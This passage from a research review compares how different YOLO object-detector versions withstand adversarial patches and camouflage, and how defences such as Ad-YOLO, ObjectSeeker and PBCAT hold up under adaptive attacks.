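| YOLOv5 | 97.5% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1% | 14% |
| YOLOv6 | 98.5% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 2% | 15% |
| YOLOv7 | 96.2% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 3% | 15% |
| YOLOv8 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 90.3% | 7% | 13% |
| YOLOX | 95.5% | 87.7% | 85.3% | 11% | 19% |
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6% | 47.9% | 26.8% | 68% | 80% |

All five YOLO versions still found at least 85% of the cars, while Faster R-CNN missed nearly three-quarters. The random pattern accounts for a large part of these losses. Against YOLOv7, ACTIVE did no better than the random pattern, and even Faster R-CNN lost over 40% of its recall to the random pattern.

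YOLOX comes last among the YOLO versions on both measures, although it came first in the comparison by Apostolidis and Papakostas. YOLOv8 is fourth in recall but narrowly first in AP. It missed more cars than YOLOv5, but AP also penalises badly placed boxes and false alarms.

All the models were large, so size is less of a problem here than in other comparisons. However, the YOLOv5 variant had a fourth, coarser grid for big objects, which may have helped it with cars at close range. The gap between YOLO and Faster R-CNN is also hard to attribute to design, because the YOLO models trained for 300 to 500 passes over the data and Faster R-CNN for about 12.

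The attacks on people had much less effect. Average recall fell by less than 20%, and most attacks had a success rate below 20%. The most effective was a repeating texture that Hu, Huang and colleagues designed to work from any side. Lian and colleagues suggest that attacks have not kept up with newer detectors. When they removed bad weather, night scenes and long distances from a test with vehicle patterns, the attacks became more effective.

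The way Lian and colleagues applied flat patches may also have contributed to the low success rates. Patches on the front of the body alone did poorly when the camera moved around, so the team spread them over the whole surface. This made the patches more visible but changed the pattern the detector received. Hu, Huang and colleagues had found that a tiled version of the 2019 patch lost most of its effect. The low success rates are therefore weak evidence of how the same detectors would perform against a new patch made for them and seen from the front.

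### Turning a red light green

Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, compared YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 by optimising patches against each. Each patch was placed under a traffic light, was two to three times as wide as the light, and was meant to make the detector label a red light as green. The detector still had to detect the light, so they used a loss that raised the wrong label's score instead of suppressing the box. In tests on image files from four traffic-light datasets, YOLOv7 was slightly more vulnerable.

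The paper gives no figures for the difference, so readers can't judge how large or consistent it was. It attributes the difference to YOLOv8's better training but doesn't test that explanation. The dataset also seems to have mattered. Pictures from the BSTLD dataset were the easiest to attack, possibly because it has only four classes, compared with up to 20 in the others. Its lights average 11 by 23 pixels, so a patch of this kind is only about 22 to 33 pixels wide in a typical picture.

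This is one of the few direct comparisons with full access to both networks, so its results don't depend on how well an attack transfers. But it concerns relabelling, and a detector that tends to keep its box while the label changes could be either better or worse at detecting a person who wears a patch.

### Patches made for classifiers, with noise added

Kumar and Agarwal (April 2026) compared four consecutive YOLO versions in *The Unseen Adversaries*. They pasted ten patches, which other researchers had optimised to fool three image classifiers, into COCO pictures and tested the detectors on these pictures with and without added noise. The shares in the table are calculated from the paper's mAP figures.

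| Detector | mAP, no attack | mAP, patch | mAP, patch and noise | Lost to patch | Lost to patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 | 9% | 57% |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 | 8% | 33% |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 | 8% | 49% |
| YOLO11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 | 9% | 44% |
| Faster R-CNN | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 | 9% | 43% |

Every detector, including Faster R-CNN, lost 8% to 9% of its mAP from the patch alone. YOLOv9 lost the most points, 4.4 compared with 3.0 for YOLOv10, but only because it started higher. Kumar and Agarwal take these losses as evidence that patches transfer from classifiers to detectors. However, the relative loss hardly varied between such different networks, so it could equally have come from the patch covering part of the picture. Kumar and Agarwal did not test a plain patch of the same size to check this.

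With noise added, the versions' results differ clearly, and YOLOv9 appears far more robust than YOLOv8, though this may be because the models tested differ in size. Kumar and Agarwal do not give the model sizes, but each of their mAP figures without an attack is close to one that Apostolidis and Papakostas list for a particular size. The next table uses these matches to compare Kumar and Agarwal's results with the effect of Gaussian noise alone in the earlier study.

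| Version | Lost to patch and noise | Closest model by mAP | That model's loss to noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 57% | Nano | 27% |
| YOLOv10 | 49% | Nano | 24% |
| YOLO11 | 44% | Small | 19% |
| YOLOv9 | 33% | Medium | 15% |

The order is the same in both columns, although the percentages aren't comparable because the studies used different noise levels. The model sizes are guesses based on accuracy, but a medium YOLOv9 would be expected to cope better with noise than a nano YOLOv8, with or without a patch. Without a test of noise alone or a comparison of equal-sized models, the 2026 results do not show that YOLOv9's design makes it harder to attack.

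### Old patches on new versions

In most of these comparisons, at least some of the attacks were optimised against a different network from the one tested. This is realistic for an attacker who doesn't know which detector a camera uses, but it favours new versions if the attacks are old. In a 2025 thesis, Quaranta found that existing patches had limited effect on newer detectors, then optimised new patches directly against YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10.

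Patches made for older detectors sometimes work on newer ones. Wang and colleagues tried two YOLOv4-tiny patches on YOLOv12s, where one worked slightly better than it had on YOLOv4-tiny and the other much worse. An attacker's choice of patch can therefore matter more than a gap of several years between two detectors.

Tests on separate pictures also don't measure how long a person stays undetected. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) optimises clothing patterns for cameras mounted high above a road, using a loss that rewards long unbroken runs of missed frames. It combines photographs, 3D models of people in random poses, and rendered sequences of movement. In physical tests, the detector's mean confidence fell from 84.30% to 39.38%. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would remove a detection at 39%, but a threshold of 0.25 would keep it, so the same pattern can succeed or fail depending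 on the threshold, which is independent of the YOLO version.

### Which version came out strongest

No version leads across the five comparisons. YOLOX is first in one and last among the YOLO versions in another, and YOLOv8 does well or badly depending on the attack and the measure. The two studies that included several sizes of each version agree that larger models tend to be more resistant. None of the five comparisons included YOLOv12 or YOLO26.

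| Comparison | Attack | Most resistant YOLO version |
|---|---|---|
| Bayer and colleagues | Patches on people, made with each of 28 detectors | Large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models |
| Apostolidis and Papakostas | Faint changes to the whole image, made with an unnamed model | Largest YOLOX by points lost; largest YOLOX and YOLO11 about equal by share lost |
| Lian and colleagues | ACTIVE camouflage on simulated cars | YOLOv5 by recall; YOLOv8 by AP, narrowly |
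| Pavlitska and colleagues | Patches that relabel traffic lights, made for the attacked model | YOLOv8, slightly ahead of YOLOv7 |
| Kumar and Agarwal | Patches made for image classifiers | No clear difference |
| Kumar and Agarwal | The same patches with added noise | YOLOv9, probably the largest model tested |

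## Why the versions differ: the proposed causes and the tests of them

Each YOLO release changes several things at once, so comparing versions doesn't show why one resists an attack better than another. Between YOLOv7 and YOLOv8, the anchor boxes, the objectness score, the box prediction method, the training code and the development team all changed. To find a cause, researchers have to change one of these and keep the rest fixed. They have done this for the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, though not in YOLO, and for the use of context in YOLOv2. Explanations involving grey padding, detection heads or attention layers are still mostly conjecture.

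### Backbone and model size

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, combined two backbones of similar size with three detectors: Faster R-CNN, DN-DETR (a transformer) and FCOS (a one-stage detector without anchors, and the closest of the three to YOLOv8). The attacks had full access to each network and could change every pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels.

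With ordinary training, the attack on the class loss cut the AP50 of all three detectors below 2%, which left almost no difference between them to explain. The researchers therefore used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. The table gives the resulting AP50 on COCO.

| Detector | Backbone | No attack | Attack on class loss | Attack on class and box losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
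| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 49.3% | 25.5% | 29.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | ConvNeXt-T | 55.4% | 32.4% | 35.9% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 46.6% | 25.2% | 24.0% |
| FCOS | ConvNeXt-T | 53.8% | 31.7% | 30.4% |
| DN-DETR | ResNet-50 | 49.1% | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| DN-DETR | ConvNeXt-T | 52.0% | 32.0% | 30.9% |

Under the attack on the class loss, the better backbone, ConvNeXt-T, added 4.3 to 6.9 points, while detectors with the same backbone differed by at most 2.5. ConvNeXt-T was also more accurate without an attack, but that explains only part of the gain, because each detector kept a larger share of its AP50 with it. Li, Chen and Hu concluded that the backbone matters more than the rest of the detector. The attack on both losses supports this conclusion less clearly, because Faster R-CNN led FCOS by more than 5 points, about as much as changing the backbone added.

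How far this applies to YOLO is uncertain. Most public YOLO weights come from ordinary training, and all three detectors collapsed when trained that way. ConvNeXt-T had also been the more robust of the two backbones as an image classifier, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of its design from that of its pretraining.

Model size is easier to study within YOLO because Ultralytics makes the different sizes of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 by multiplying the depth and width of the same layers. Comparing sizes of one version therefore comes close to a controlled experiment. The comparisons of versions found that larger models tend to resist attacks better. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that image changes made with larger models work better against smaller ones, and that the largest YOLOv8 was the best model for making them.

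A larger network may have more ways to recognise a person, so an attack may have to disable more of them. To test this, researchers would need to attack each size of network using its own gradients and train several copies of each size, because two copies of the same network can differ by chance.

### Training and the grey-padding hypothesis

Augmentation varies the training pictures, and regularisation limits how closely a network can fit them. Either might make a detector less dependent on the details that an attack changes. Pavlitska and colleagues attributed YOLOv8's small advantage over YOLOv7 to better training, but they didn't test this.

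There is good evidence that training can change robustness when the design stays the same. With ordinary training, Li, Chen and Hu's Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone had an AP50 of 0.1% under the attack on the class loss. Adversarial training raised it to 18.6%, or to 25.5% when the backbone had already been trained on attacked images.

Even a routine training setting can affect robustness. In a separate test on PASCAL VOC, replacing one optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, with another lowered AP50 under attack from 29.0% to 21.2%. When the backbone's learning rate was cut to a tenth of the normal rate, the same replacement raised AP50 under attack from 31.1% to 32.2%. Two YOLO versions from different teams may therefore differ in robustness because of training settings unrelated to their layers.

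Bayer and colleagues' grey-padding hypothesis is that the network learns to give low scores to mid-grey areas because the mid-grey that fills the gaps in mosaic training images never contains an object. A grey square on a person might then count as evidence of background, as well as hiding part of the body.

Mosaic training can't fully explain the effect of grey squares, because plain grey squares lowered AP considerably in Wu and colleagues' 2019 tests, before YOLOv4 introduced mosaic training. Covering part of a person clearly causes much of the drop, though the tests don't show whether another shade would have lowered AP less.

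To test this directly, researchers would train three copies of one detector that differ only in whether the filling is mid-grey, dark grey or random noise. They would then place squares of many shades on people. If the hypothesis is right, mid-grey squares should disrupt the first copy unusually strongly, dark grey squares should do the same to the second, and no shade should stand out for the third.

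### Patches that act from a distance

An object's surroundings help a detector identify it, because a blurred shape on a pavement is more likely to be a pedestrian than the same shape in the sky. Because the detector uses these surroundings, a patch beside an object can also affect the object's score, as Lee and Kolter's patch did.

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, tested this on YOLOv2. They put a 100-by-100-pixel patch in the top left corner of 416-pixel images from PASCAL VOC, using only images where the patch touched no object of the attacked class. They also ignored false detections at the patch itself, so that a fall in mAP would mostly reflect missed objects. White squares and random noise had almost no effect, but a patch optimised separately for each image cut mAP from 76.0% to 55.4%.

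They then trained versions of YOLOv2 that used less context, and optimised new patches against each one. The table gives the results for patches that had to work on any image containing the attacked class.

| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 56.2% | 20.6 |
| Training penalised influence from outside the box | 76.1% | 64.8% | 11.3 |
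| Training pictures had objects pasted into unusual scenes | 65.7% | 60.4% | 5.3 |
| Later layers had a narrower field of view | 59.6% | 59.6% | 0 |

This is the clearest controlled evidence for any of the proposed causes. Three ways of limiting context all weakened the attack. The narrowest field of view stopped it completely, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 17 points. The penalty during training removed nearly half of the damage and lowered accuracy by less than a point.

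The effect varied greatly between classes. AP for aeroplanes fell from 79.3% to 29.7%, but AP for people fell only from 75.4% to 65.2%, and AP for dining tables hardly changed. Detecting aeroplanes may depend more on context because they usually appear against the sky or a runway, though the aeroplane test used only 68 images.

The experiment concerns distant patches, but a patch on a shirt lies inside the person's box, so limiting the detector's view to the box would not remove the patch's influence. A wide field of view might even help the detector in this case, because it could still use the surroundings to infer that a person is present.

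Use of context may explain some differences between detectors. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) ranked YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 among the five detectors most resistant to one patch attack on satellite images when the patches lay on the objects, but neither was in the top five when the patches lay outside them. This could be because YOLO relies more on context than the other detectors, but the ranking alone can't establish that. Researchers could test how YOLO versions differ in their use of context by moving a patch away from a person step by step and measuring how quickly its effect fades in each version.

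### Objectness, heads and label assignment

Removing the objectness score might make a detector harder to fool if that score is an easy target. Thys and colleagues' results on YOLOv2 suggested that it is, but Saha and colleagues found no advantage in attacking it on the same version. Saha and colleagues' corner patches cut mAP from 76.0% to 55.4% when optimised to lower class scores and to 58.5% when optimised to lower objectness, even though the objectness attack ran for up to 2,000 steps per image instead of 250. The two studies differ in patch position and success measure, so the better target may depend on the attack.

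An attacker can target YOLOv8's class score instead, but removing objectness could still change how easily a patch can lower the confidence.

Developers have already trained the kinds of models that could answer this question. The YOLOv6 team trained three sizes of its detector with and without an objectness score, but reported only their accuracy. Attacking both models in each pair, with a loss suited to each model's outputs, would isolate the effect of objectness. The YOLOv10 team trained a small YOLOv8 in three versions, one with a one-to-many head, one with a one-to-one head and one with both. Attacking all three would show whether the second head affects vulnerability.

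Label assignment needs a separate test because it determines how many locations are trained to detect each person. Researchers could train copies of one network with different numbers of positive locations per object and attack each copy. The experiment by Li, Chen and Hu can't isolate the effect of label assignment, because Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR also differ in their heads and much else.

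### Attention layers

Attention might let a patch affect more of the image, or it might help the detector use the parts of a person that remain visible. The evidence doesn't favour either possibility. DN-DETR uses attention to turn features into boxes, and its results under attack were close to those of the other two detectors with the same backbone. In the satellite study, a detector with an attention-based backbone, Swin Transformer, ranked first against the 2019 patch method but fell below the top five when patches lay outside the objects.

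In Bayer and colleagues' comparison, patches made with RT-DETR, another detector with attention, disrupted its detections less than patches made with some other detectors did. This suggests that RT-DETR seemed hard to attack because the attack was poorly suited to it. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, 2025) describes an attack that learns which parts of an image to change, and reports that it worked on twelve detection transformers. Weak results from older attacks are therefore not good evidence that attention protects a detector.

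A controlled test would replace the attention layers in YOLOv12 with convolutional layers that need a similar amount of computation, then train and attack both versions in the same way.

### Shared architecture or shared training pictures

Patches often transfer between YOLO versions. Yan, Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because the versions share architectural features. But their patches also transferred to Faster R-CNN, which has a very different architecture. Another possible cause is shared training images, which could lead the detectors to rely on the same visual details. Bayer and colleagues compared 28 detectors, all trained on COCO, so their study can't separate the two explanations.

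Staff, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors*, varied how much the training sets of two detectors overlapped. According to Bayer and colleagues, attacks transferred better when the overlap was larger.

Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, varied both the architecture and the training images. They trained two sizes each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on every combination of three ship datasets, using the same settings, which gave 42 detectors. They used each one to attack all 42, making faint changes to images so that the target would report ships that weren't there.

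The source architecture mattered when the two detectors shared training pictures. YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 were the best sources, and a tiny YOLOv3 was the worst. When the detectors shared no ship pictures, the researchers found no significant difference between the architectures (p = 0.76). Training the source on more datasets helped only when it could create an overlap with the target's data.

The paper seems to have swapped the numbers of attacks in its two groups. Of the 49 possible pairings of training sets, 12 have no pictures in common, so the group without overlap should have 432 attacks and the group with overlap 1,332. The paper's test statistics fit these corrected numbers better, so its conclusion probably stands. A more basic limitation is that the detectors started from weights trained on COCO, so even those with no ship pictures in common shared some training data.

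Training on the same images is not enough to make attacks transfer well between detectors. In the attacks by Xie and colleagues, perturbations transferred well between Faster R-CNNs with the same backbone but different training sets, and poorly to a different backbone, although all the networks were trained on PASCAL VOC. The names of the training sets suggest that they overlapped, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of architecture and data either.

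Researchers could separate the effects of architecture and training data by splitting COCO into two halves and training two architectures from scratch on each. They could then compare how well adversarial images transfer between detectors that share only their architecture and between detectors that share only their training images.

### Differences that come from the test

Before looking for a cause, researchers need to check that a difference between versions is real. A common error is a loss function that reads the wrong output, as when code written for YOLOv2 treats one of YOLOv8's box numbers as objectness. YOLO26 creates a similar risk within a single version, because Ultralytics changed its default head. The one-to-one head returns up to 300 detections with six numbers each, the fifth being the confidence. The one-to-many head returns 84 numbers for each of 8,400 candidates, with the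 two dimensions in the opposite order.

A script that takes the fifth entry along the last dimension gets all the confidences from the one-to-one head. From the one-to-many head, it gets the 84 numbers of a single candidate near the top left corner of the picture. The largest of these is normally a box coordinate, so the optimiser would adjust a box in the corner while the person's score stayed high.

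A loss can also use the right score and still fail, because the gradient doesn't reach the image or gives a poor direction. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that it can make a model seem more robust than it is. The sigmoid function is a mild example, since its gradient is close to zero at both ends. In a stronger example, some two-head detectors stop the one-to-one head's gradient from reaching the shared features.

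Whether this barrier affects an attack depends on the software version. In an older copy of the code, which the user sunsmarterjieleaf posted on Hugging Face, the barrier is always active. In the code that Ultralytics had published by November 2026, it is active only in training mode. The same attack on the same weights could therefore succeed with one version and fail with the other. A researcher can check for the problem by computing the gradient of each head's score separately and confirming that neither is zero.

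Poorly chosen attack settings, like masked gradients, can make a detector look more robust than it is. The developers of a defence called AARD reported an AP50 of 41.5% under attack, but their test used steps as large as the total change allowed. When Li, Chen and Hu re-tested AARD with steps a quarter of that size, AP50 fell to 0.7%, compared with 1.3% for the undefended detector. Oversized steps also affected the PGD results in the 2025 comparison of 42 YOLO models.

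Unequal accuracy before the attack also distorts comparisons, and the choice of test images can make this worse. In the tests on COCO, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone kept 55% of its AP on large objects under attack but only 37% on small ones. The same detector would therefore look weaker on a test set of distant pedestrians than on one of close-ups. Researchers could compare two versions more fairly by counting only the people that both detect before the attack.

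The last of these errors is to test a new detector only with patches made for an old one. Saha and colleagues showed that this can mislead even when the detector's weights stay the same. Blurring each image before detection raised mAP under their patch from 56.2% to 71.5%, but mAP fell to 53.3% when they optimised a new patch with the blur in place. A new YOLO version changes far more than a blur does, so an old patch's failure against it is weak evidence that a patch optimised for it would also fail.

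## 2021 to 2026: making YOLO harder to fool

A defence that stops old patches may fail against new ones, as Saha and colleagues' blurring test illustrates. Much of the disagreement about patch defences concerns whether they have been tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one optimised with the defence in place, and how good that attack was.

### A class for patches

*Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) adds a "patch" class to YOLOv2. Only the last layer changes, so the new detector, Ad-YOLO, runs about as fast as the original. It is meant to detect both the patch and the person wearing it, which is possible because YOLOv2 can detect overlapping objects.

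Ad-YOLO needs examples of patches to learn from. Ji and colleagues optimised patches against YOLOv2 with the 2019 method, retrained YOLOv2 on pictures containing them, and then optimised new patches against the retrained network. Three rounds of this gave four networks, including the original. The researchers ran the optimisation five times on each network and saved ten patches per run, for a total of 200. They trained Ad-YOLO on 160 of these and kept 40 for testing.

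The extra class lowered mAP on PASCAL VOC only from 73.05% to 72.35%. Ji and colleagues then optimised a new patch against Ad-YOLO, which reduced its AP for people from 86.91% to 80.31%. By comparison, a patch made for YOLOv2 reduced that detector's AP from 88.13% to 33.93%.

However, the attack on Ad-YOLO still minimised objectness, and Ad-YOLO is trained to detect patches as objects too. The box around the patch may therefore have the highest objectness in the picture, in which case the optimiser reduces the patch's objectness instead of the person's. A loss on the "person" score would avoid this, but Ji and colleagues did not try one.

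Two later studies tested Ad-YOLO's approach under different conditions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used Ad-YOLO's "patch" boxes to black out patches before a separate detector processed the image. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach with adaptive attacks in experiments based on Faster R-CNN.

| Test | Attack | AP for people, undefended | AP for people, defended |
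|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, YOLOv2 | New patch that lowers objectness | 33.93% | 80.31% |
| Zheng and colleagues, YOLOv2 | Average of several patches made for the undefended detector | 21.73% | 57.01% |
| Li and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | Adaptive patch | 37.3% | 39.0% |
| Li and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | Adaptive clothing texture | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The detectors differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the adaptive attacks removed almost all of the benefit.

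Ad-YOLO also failed against patches designed to make a detector report a person who isn't there. On five of the six detectors in the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, such patches worked slightly better with the defence than without it. The researchers explain that Ad-YOLO labelled these patches as people.

### Finding the patch and masking it

Most later methods leave the detector alone and add a separate program that finds the patch and paints over it. They look for different signs:

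- SAC uses a network trained to outline patches.
- LGS looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply.
- NAPGuard is a second object detector, trained to find patches, including natural-looking ones.
- NutNet compresses and rebuilds the image with a network that has learned to rebuild only ordinary pictures, then masks the areas that come out wrong.
- PAD uses a general-purpose segmentation model to find regions that don't match their surroundings.

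Zheng and colleagues compared these and other defences on 11 detectors, including five YOLO versions up to YOLOv7. The table gives AP for detecting people, averaged over the detectors.

| Defence | With patches | Without patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74% | 92.70% |
| SAC | 60.88% | 92.70% |
| LGS | 71.58% | 86.64% |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 92.68% |
| PAD | 76.12% | 91.41% |
| NutNet | 76.53% | 89.41% |

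Some failures don't show up in the averages. On YOLOv7, the newest YOLO version in the test, NutNet slightly lowered AP under attack, from 65.14% to 63.66%. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. It also tended to mask the people in photographs of printed patches.

The defence that locates patches most precisely is not necessarily the most effective. NAPGuard's masks matched the true position of the patches best, but NutNet, whose masks were only average in accuracy, let the fewest attacks succeed. A rough mask may still cover enough of a patch's pattern to stop it from working. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence by how well the detector finds people, although some earlier studies had reported only how well the defence found patches.

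They also concluded that natural-looking patches are harder to defend against. SAC raised AP by 12 points under the garish T-SEA patches but made no difference under natural-looking patches from an image generator. However, the T-SEA patches did more damage both with and without SAC. With SAC, AP was 48.79% under T-SEA patches and 73.47% under the generated ones.

The range of patches used in training mattered a lot. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their dataset of 94 patch types, leaving out the pattern that Wu and colleagues had designed. SAC's AP under that pattern rose from 4.17% to 71.29%. The same retraining raised Ad-YOLO's AP only from 18.29% to 22.36%.

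### How these defences fared against adaptive attacks

In the supplement, Zheng and colleagues cover ten defences and note that the original papers for only five of them discussed adaptive attacks. They repeated those attacks and designed their own for the other five defences. They found that adaptive attacks could bypass many of the defences, and that SAC was very easy to bypass. LGS detects sharp differences between pixels, so they defeated it by adding a smoothness term to the attack's loss.

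PAD held up best, but it faced a weaker test than SAC. Its attackers could not compute a gradient through its segmentation model, so they only required the patch to resemble its surroundings. PAD's good result may partly reflect gradient masking. An attacker might do better by training a differentiable substitute for the segmentation model.

DIFFender uses a diffusion model to find and repaint patches, and Zheng and colleagues attribute its robustness to the model's randomness. There is a similar doubt about this defence, because an attacker can average the gradient over many random runs, just as expectation over transformation averages it over many views.

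They give a more convincing reason why two other methods, Zmask and Jedi, resist attacks. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the network, and Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where the pixels are hard to predict. A patch may need these properties to work, so suppressing them would also weaken it. Tests by Li and colleagues partly support this. Against an adaptive version of the 2019 patch, Jedi kept AP at 64.4%, the best result of ten defences that did not use adversarial training. Against an adaptive clothing texture, however, its AP was 2.3%, and none of the ten exceeded 6%.

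### ObjectSeeker: a guarantee from half an image

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, including adaptive ones. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) gives such a proof for attacks that use a single patch to hide an object.

ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse. This gives 120 masked images.

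Suppose a pedestrian has a patch on the right shoulder. One of the vertical lines passes just to the left of the patch, and blacking out everything to the right of that line removes the whole patch. The detector's output for the rest of the image is then the same as it would be without an attack. If the detector recognises the pedestrian from the left side of the body, nothing the attacker prints on the patch can prevent that detection. The defender doesn't need to know where the patch is, because ObjectSeeker tries every line.

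The method produces many duplicate boxes. ObjectSeeker therefore deletes a box found in a masked image if a box of the same class from the full image covers more than 60% of it. An attacker might try to exploit this rule by creating a false box in the full image that deletes the good one. The proof shows why this fails. Write $g$ for the true box around the object, $m$ for the box from the masked image, $b$ for the box that deletes it, and $|\cdot|$ for area. Then

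$$\frac{|b\cap g|}{|g|}\;>\;\frac{0.6\,|m|-|m\setminus g|}{|g|}$$

where $m\setminus g$ is the part of $m$ that lies outside the object. If the pedestrian's box measures 100 by 200 pixels and $m$ covers the left 60 columns of it, the right-hand side is 7,200 divided by 20,000, or 0.36. Any box that deletes $m$ must therefore cover more than 36% of the pedestrian, so the detector still reports the person. ObjectSeeker finally merges the remaining boxes that overlap strongly, which can't reduce how much of the person they cover.

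To certify an object, the researchers check every position a patch of a given size could take. For each position, at least one masked image without the patch must yield a box for which the right-hand side is positive. The check needs the object's true box, so it works only on labelled test images. An operator can therefore learn what share of a dataset's objects the guarantee covers, but not whether it covers a particular person on camera.

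The table gives this share for a square patch covering 1% of the image. The detector is YOLOR, a one-stage model from a team that included two of YOLOv7's developers.

| Dataset | AP50, undefended | AP50, ObjectSeeker | Certified, patch far away | Certified, patch close by | Certified, patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 94.3% | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | 70.3% | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

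The last column applies to a patch on a shirt. The guarantee covers few objects in that column because the attacker may put the patch in the middle of the body, and every half-image without the patch then shows less than half of the person. The standard of success is also lenient. Any overlap with the object counts, so the merged box could be much larger than the person or cover only part of one arm.

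These shares are minimums, and ObjectSeeker may well detect objects it cannot certify. On YOLOv3, Zheng and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker raised AP under a T-SEA patch from 32.20% to 69.16%. NutNet reached 87.42% in the same test but offers no guarantee against a different attack.

ObjectSeeker's main drawback is the computation it needs, because it runs the detector 121 times per image. Xiang and colleagues estimated that it could process 25 frames per second with eight GPUs and other optimisations. The standard version also assumes a single patch. A version that combines pairs of masks certified only 5.1% of objects when the attacker could place two smaller patches, at least one of them on the object. That test checked only a sample of the possible positions.

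### When the whole background is the patch

In *Adversarial Background*, a 2025 poster, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues attacked ObjectSeeker with a texture that fills the scene around a person. In simulation, the texture cut the recall of YOLOv5s for people by 43 percentage points without a defence and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker active. They also displayed the texture on a 70-inch monitor, where it prevented detection in 70% of video frames.

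The attack falls outside ObjectSeeker's guarantee, so it doesn't contradict the proof. ObjectSeeker needs a line with the entire patch on one side, but a texture that fills the scene crosses every line, so every masked image still contains part of it. Xiang and colleagues' certification procedure would certify no object in such a scene.

The result does show how much depends on the assumption of a single, limited patch. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall for patches away from the object barely changed as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, but ObjectSeeker can cope with a larger patch only while some line avoids it. Saha and colleagues' method of training a detector to rely less on an object's surroundings may be better suited to this attack, although the poster's abstract reports no test of it.

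### Training on patches and faint noise together

Adversarial training changes the detector's weights instead of the image. It solves two problems at once:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner step looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that most increases the loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce it.

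Li and colleagues' method, PBCAT, alters every pixel in the image by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels and adds a much stronger patch to about half of the objects. The patch goes in a random position inside the object's box, because the detector could learn to use a patch in a fixed position as a clue to where the box lies. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the 32 where the loss has the largest gradients. In a box of 100 by 200 pixels, the full patch is about 63 pixels wide, and the 32 squares cover about 10% of the box.

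Finding the best attack for every training picture would be slow. PBCAT saves time by computing the gradients for the pixels and the weights in the same backward pass and reusing the pixel changes from one step to the next. It also starts from a backbone already trained on attacked images.

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO, then attacked each trained detector with full access to its gradients. They tested the 2019 patch method on INRIA photographs, and two clothing patterns, a repeating texture and a camouflage design, on computer-generated people placed in real scenes. The table gives AP50 for people.

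| Training | 2019 patch method | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Faint noise only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Full PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Training on square patches alone did not help even against patches. Adding them to the faint noise improved AP under the patch attack but lowered it under both clothing patterns. Selecting squares by their gradients made the combination effective against all three attacks. When the researchers chose the squares at random instead, AP under the repeating texture was only 14.2%.

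The full method lowered AP on unaltered INRIA photographs from 96.2% to 95.4%. PBCAT's result is the strongest of any defence in this section, because the attackers had full access and the method adds no step that blocks their gradients.

But Li and colleagues did not test YOLO, and the gains varied between detectors. On FCOS, the closest of their three detectors to YOLOv8, PBCAT raised AP under the patch attack only from 53.9% to 58.0%, but raised it under the repeating texture from 0% to 55.1%. On DN-DETR, a transformer detector, AP under that texture reached only 16.8%.

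### Mixed attacks and the transformer DINO

Research on faint changes to the whole image also suggests that training works better with a variety of attacks. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) further trained YOLOv3 on images altered by different attacks. OSFD disrupts the network's internal features and causes errors of every kind, while EBAD makes the detector mislabel objects. The table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC, with EBAD at its strongest setting.

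| Further training on | No attack | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.8% | 28.1% | 8.3% |
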